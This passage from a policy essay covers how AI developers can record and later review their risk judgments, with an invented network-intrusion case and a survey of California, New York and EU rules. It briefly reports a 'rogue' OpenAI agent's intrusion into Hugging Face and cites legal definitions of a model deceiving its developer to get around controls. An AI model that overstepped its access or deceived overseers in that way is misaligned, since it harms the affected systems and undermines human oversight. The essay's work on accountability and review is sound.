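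Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers, would make reviewers less financially dependent on any one developer. If five developers paid equally into a fund and a separate panel assigned the reviewers, a reviewer who angered one developer would have much less to lose than one who worked for that developer alone. The panel could also assign reviewers for several years at a time, so that no developer could replace them after an unwelcome report. But each developer would still control its own files, and without a legal duty to open them, it could leave the fund as soon as a review became uncomfortable.

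## What should a developer record beforehand and do afterwards?

A reviewer with full access to a company's files will still learn little if nobody wrote down an estimate or a doubt before the outcome. Developers can prevent this by writing a page or two about each judgment that affects whether they train, release or restrict a model.

### The decision record

The record should start with a probability, a deadline, and an event defined clearly enough that two people would independently agree on whether it happened. A range also helps because it shows how firm the estimate is. For example, "2%, probably between 1% and 4%" is firmer than "2%, but it could be 15%". Staff still have to choose a single figure, since nobody can score a forecast of "1% to 15%".

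The developer should next record the evidence and assumptions behind the judgment. People often don't notice their most harmful assumptions, as when Anthropic overlooked its contractors, so the record should also list where staff looked for danger.

Each participant should write down an estimate before the discussion starts, and the developer should keep all the estimates on record. Anyone who disagrees with the final figure can add a dissent, signed so that a reviewer can question them later. The dissent should give a reason and describe the evidence that would settle the matter, and the person leading the assessment must answer it in writing.

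Developers should accept anonymous dissents from risk estimates, because some people will be afraid to sign theirs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, already requires large developers to give staff who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. Anthropic (2026) describes an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its safety commitments. But an employee who thinks a 2% risk estimate should be 10% has no violation to report and may not see a serious danger.

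The record should also name the observations that would reopen the question, and who will watch for them. An entry such as "new evidence of danger" would be too vague, because staff could argue each time that the evidence was not really new. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a similar requirement. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk "would no longer hold".

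Staff should save a dated, read-only copy of the decision record and enter any later change as a new version. They should also keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. These technical records help explain what the agent did, and the decision record shows what people expected it to do.

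### When to start a review

A developer should decide in advance what will trigger a review, or it will be tempted to hold one only when the press is asking questions. Reasonable triggers include:

- Someone makes one of the observations that the record names.
- A harmful event or a near miss occurs.
- A model shows an ability that staff had judged unlikely, or a safeguard turns out not to work.
- The developer changes a rating or rewords a threshold with no new test result to explain it.
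- A dissenter produces new evidence.
- A year has passed, and reviewers draw a random sample of judgments that met no surprise.

Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. Ezell and colleagues point out that reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry collect them alongside accidents, so investigators can look for patterns as well as individual causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses near-miss reporting among its lessons from nine case studies of such industries. The EU code counts any situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which might include much of what happens in a testing lab. A narrower rule would work better for triggering a review, such as "at least one safeguard failed, and only another safeguard or luck prevented serious harm".

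The yearly sample can be small. If staff left objections unanswered in 20% of judgments, a random sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one such judgment, and a sample of five would have a 67% chance.

### An invented case

On March 2, a developer's staff assess whether a new model can break into a company's computer network by itself. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if they think this is more than 5% likely.

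| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By September 2, someone will show that this model can take over our standard simulated network, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts. |
| Estimate | 2%, probably between 1% and 4% |
| Evidence | The model failed in all 40 attempts, each lasting two hours. |
| Main assumption | More time would make little difference, as with our previous model. |
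| Individual estimates before discussion | 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 15% |
| Signed dissent | The engineer who estimated 15% thinks newer models make better use of long attempts, and proposes ten attempts of 20 hours each, for $6,000. |
| Reply | "We saw no benefit last time." |
| What would reopen the question | Any success on this network, by anyone |

The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards. On July 2, an outside team reports that the model took over the network in four of ten attempts, each lasting up to 20 hours. Nobody has been harmed.

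The developer immediately restricts long unattended runs and begins a new risk assessment, since neither should wait for the review. It copies the March files before anyone discusses them, then appoints outside reviewers, half of whom assess the files without knowing the outcome.

To check accuracy, the reviewers confirm that the outside team used the model and software versions available in March. The event that the staff had thought very unlikely therefore did happen. This doesn't show that the staff's estimates are generally too low, because they had also given about 2% to 30 other events, none of which occurred. If 2% was right for all 31, there was a 47% chance that at least one would occur.

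The reviewers find a clearer fault when they examine whether the estimate was reasonable. The 40 failures were strong evidence about two-hour attempts, because a model able to succeed in three of ten such attempts would fail 40 times in a row less than once in a million. But they were almost no evidence about longer attempts. The staff tell the reviewers that they would have given the model a 50% chance of success if more time did help. Their 2% estimate therefore implied only a 4% chance that more time would help, and their only evidence for this was one older model. If they had put that chance at 20%, their estimate would have been 10%, and the policy would have required the extra safeguards. The blind and informed reviewers agree that the 2% estimate was unreasonable on March 2.

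The finding on dissent is more favourable to the group. Five of the six people privately gave low estimates before they met, so they don't appear to have been hiding doubts. The engineer who did have doubts expressed them clearly, so encouraging staff to speak up would not have helped. The reply did not address the engineer's point about newer models, and the summary sent to executives left out the dissent.

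The reviewers recommend three changes to the method. Testers should keep lengthening attempts until extra time stops improving the results. If a dissenter proposes a test costing less than $10,000, the developer should run it or explain in writing why not. The summary for executives should include every dissent and the highest individual estimate.

A developer that asked only whether it had been wrong might have raised all its estimates or told staff to be more careful, but neither would have fixed the two-hour limit.

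### Following through

Each recommendation needs one named owner and a due date. The IMF left reforms undone after earlier crises. Sending the developer's board a list of overdue recommendations every quarter makes that harder to do.

Someone other than the owner should then check whether the change worked, not just whether staff made it. In the invented case, the developer could try the longer tests on an older model whose abilities it now knows well, to see whether they reveal abilities that the two-hour tests missed. After six months, a reviewer could read every dissent that proposed a test requiring little time or money, and count how many led to a test or a proper answer. If a change takes a lot of time or money and achieves nothing, the developer should drop it.

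The developer should also look for other judgments that relied on the same mistaken assumption. This may well be the most valuable step, because the event that prompted the review has already happened, but surprises from the other judgments may not have. Suppose staff in the invented case remember five other assessments that used the two-hour limit, but a search of the test settings finds 14. They repeat all 14 with longer attempts, and two ratings change, including one from the nine assessments nobody remembered. The search should check the settings directly because staff can be wrong about them, as Anthropic found when its first search for break-ins missed one.

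### Do debriefs and accountability improve judgment?

Good evidence shows that people perform better after structured debriefs, in which they go over a specific event together and work out what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, or 0.67 standard deviations. At that effect size, the average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who did not.

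Reviewing successes also helps. In *After-Event Reviews*, Ellis and Davidi (2005) found that soldiers who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more over a series of navigation exercises than soldiers who reviewed only their failures. This supports reviewing the yearly sample of judgments that were not followed by a surprise.

These results probably apply to work that a developer's staff do often and get quick feedback on, such as running tests and responding to alerts. OpenAI's on-call staff, who let a test continue on June 27, presumably handle many alerts, so regular debriefs might help them a lot. The results apply much less well to estimates of catastrophic risk. A soldier who takes a wrong turn finds out the same day, but someone who underestimates a 1% yearly risk will most likely see nothing go wrong for decades. A debrief could do harm if the group concludes from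 a lucky result that its reasoning was sound.

Research on accountability is less settled. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed many experiments and concluded that people think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that holding people accountable for how they reached their judgments improved those judgments, while holding them accountable for the outcome made the judgments noisier.

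A larger and longer experiment complicates this result. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Holding people accountable for both produced better forecasts than accountability for reasoning alone, and more sharing than accountability for accuracy alone.

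Forecasters in that tournament soon learned whether they had been right. Rare catastrophes seldom provide such quick feedback, so judging staff on outcomes would mostly reward complacency. Suppose the true risk is 2% a year, and one employee says 2% every year while another says zero. There is an 82% chance that nothing happens in ten years, and if nothing does, the employee who said zero has the better score. A sensible developer would therefore hold staff to account for accuracy on frequent, checkable forecasts, and for their reasoning on catastrophic risks. The danger of judging people only on their reasoning is that they may learn to fill in forms well.

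### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU all have rules about reporting serious events, but none expressly requires a developer to find out whether a past risk judgment was reasonable when its staff made it.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an event | Duty to look again at earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Review the company's safety framework every year |
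| RAISE Act, New York, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Review the safety framework every year |
| EU code | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm | Update the risk assessment when events materially undermine it, and assess the safety framework at least every year |

California's definition of a reportable event is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke the deception. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first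 rogue AI hacks* that the Hugging Face intrusion fell outside the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks, the written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, every year. A developer could revise every procedure without checking any past risk ratings. Developers must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These assessments cover current risk, but the summaries would give a later reviewer dated evidence of what the company believed.

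California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. This is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Anthropic's commitment to look back on certain past decisions is in the voluntary policy, so California probably could not fine it simply for failing to keep that commitment.

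The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of a reportable event and requires regular summaries of risks from internal use. The maximum fine rises to $3 million for violations after the first. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026.

The EU code comes closest to requiring a retrospective review. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident. They must also analyse the incident's root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could complete this incident investigation without asking what its staff had expected.

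The code also requires signatories to update a model's risk report if they have reason to think the report's case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include a near miss, a change in the model's abilities, and signs that the earlier assessment was "materially inaccurate". For their most capable models, signatories generally have to provide an update at least every six months. They must explain in each update what changed and why, but they don't have to assess whether the earlier version was reasonable.

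Two other provisions could support a proper review. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, and a reviewer could later score those estimates. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments, and the code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one possible source of that uncertainty. A developer would have to measure its past accuracy to allow for it, but the code does not specify how or require anyone to publish the result.

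Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

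### Will honest records be used against the company?

Lawyers may reasonably advise a developer not to write any of this down, because a signed dissent that managers ignored could be very damaging in a lawsuit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November 2026 Bonta sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

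A developer that keeps no decision records will still have emails and chat messages, which are often more damaging. People write them carelessly, and a prosecutor can pick out the most alarming ones. A decision record also contains the evidence against those concerns and the reply to each objection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that relies on this exemption will need evidence of what its staff knew at the time.

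Good records therefore help careful developers in court. They also hurt careless ones, which is fair but gives the developers who most need records the strongest reason not to keep them, so voluntary record-keeping will probably not be enough. Legislators could require the records and, in return, bar the use of a review's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, as American law does for air-crash investigations. Courts should still be able to see the original records, because otherwise a company could hide an old document by attaching it to a review.

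Staff might also protect themselves by inflating their estimates. If everyone starts writing 10% for dangers that occur 1% of the time, scoring a large set of forecasts will reveal the inflation.

### Trade secrets and short-lived models

A review doesn't have to expose trade secrets, because reviewers can read material that the public never sees. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a developer to remove trade secrets from the documents it must publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted risk reports, unless national security law requires redactions. In the invented case, the developer could publish its 2% estimate, the outside result and the mistake about two-hour attempts without helping competitors much.

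A review is still useful if the developer has replaced the model by the time it ends, because the staff and their methods usually outlast the model. In the invented case, the two-hour limit affected 14 other assessments and would have affected the next model too. The developer can also report in two stages, first after two weeks on what it should change immediately, then a few months later on reasonableness and dissent.

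Replacing a model makes it harder to check the accuracy of its rating, because reviewers may need to run the old model. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not do so. Developers should therefore keep a secure copy of each model they have rated, along with its test environment and the monitoring tools they used with it, until the period for reviewing the rating ends. For the most serious ratings, that period could reasonably be ten years, which is how long the EU code requires signatories to keep their documentation after a model goes on the market.
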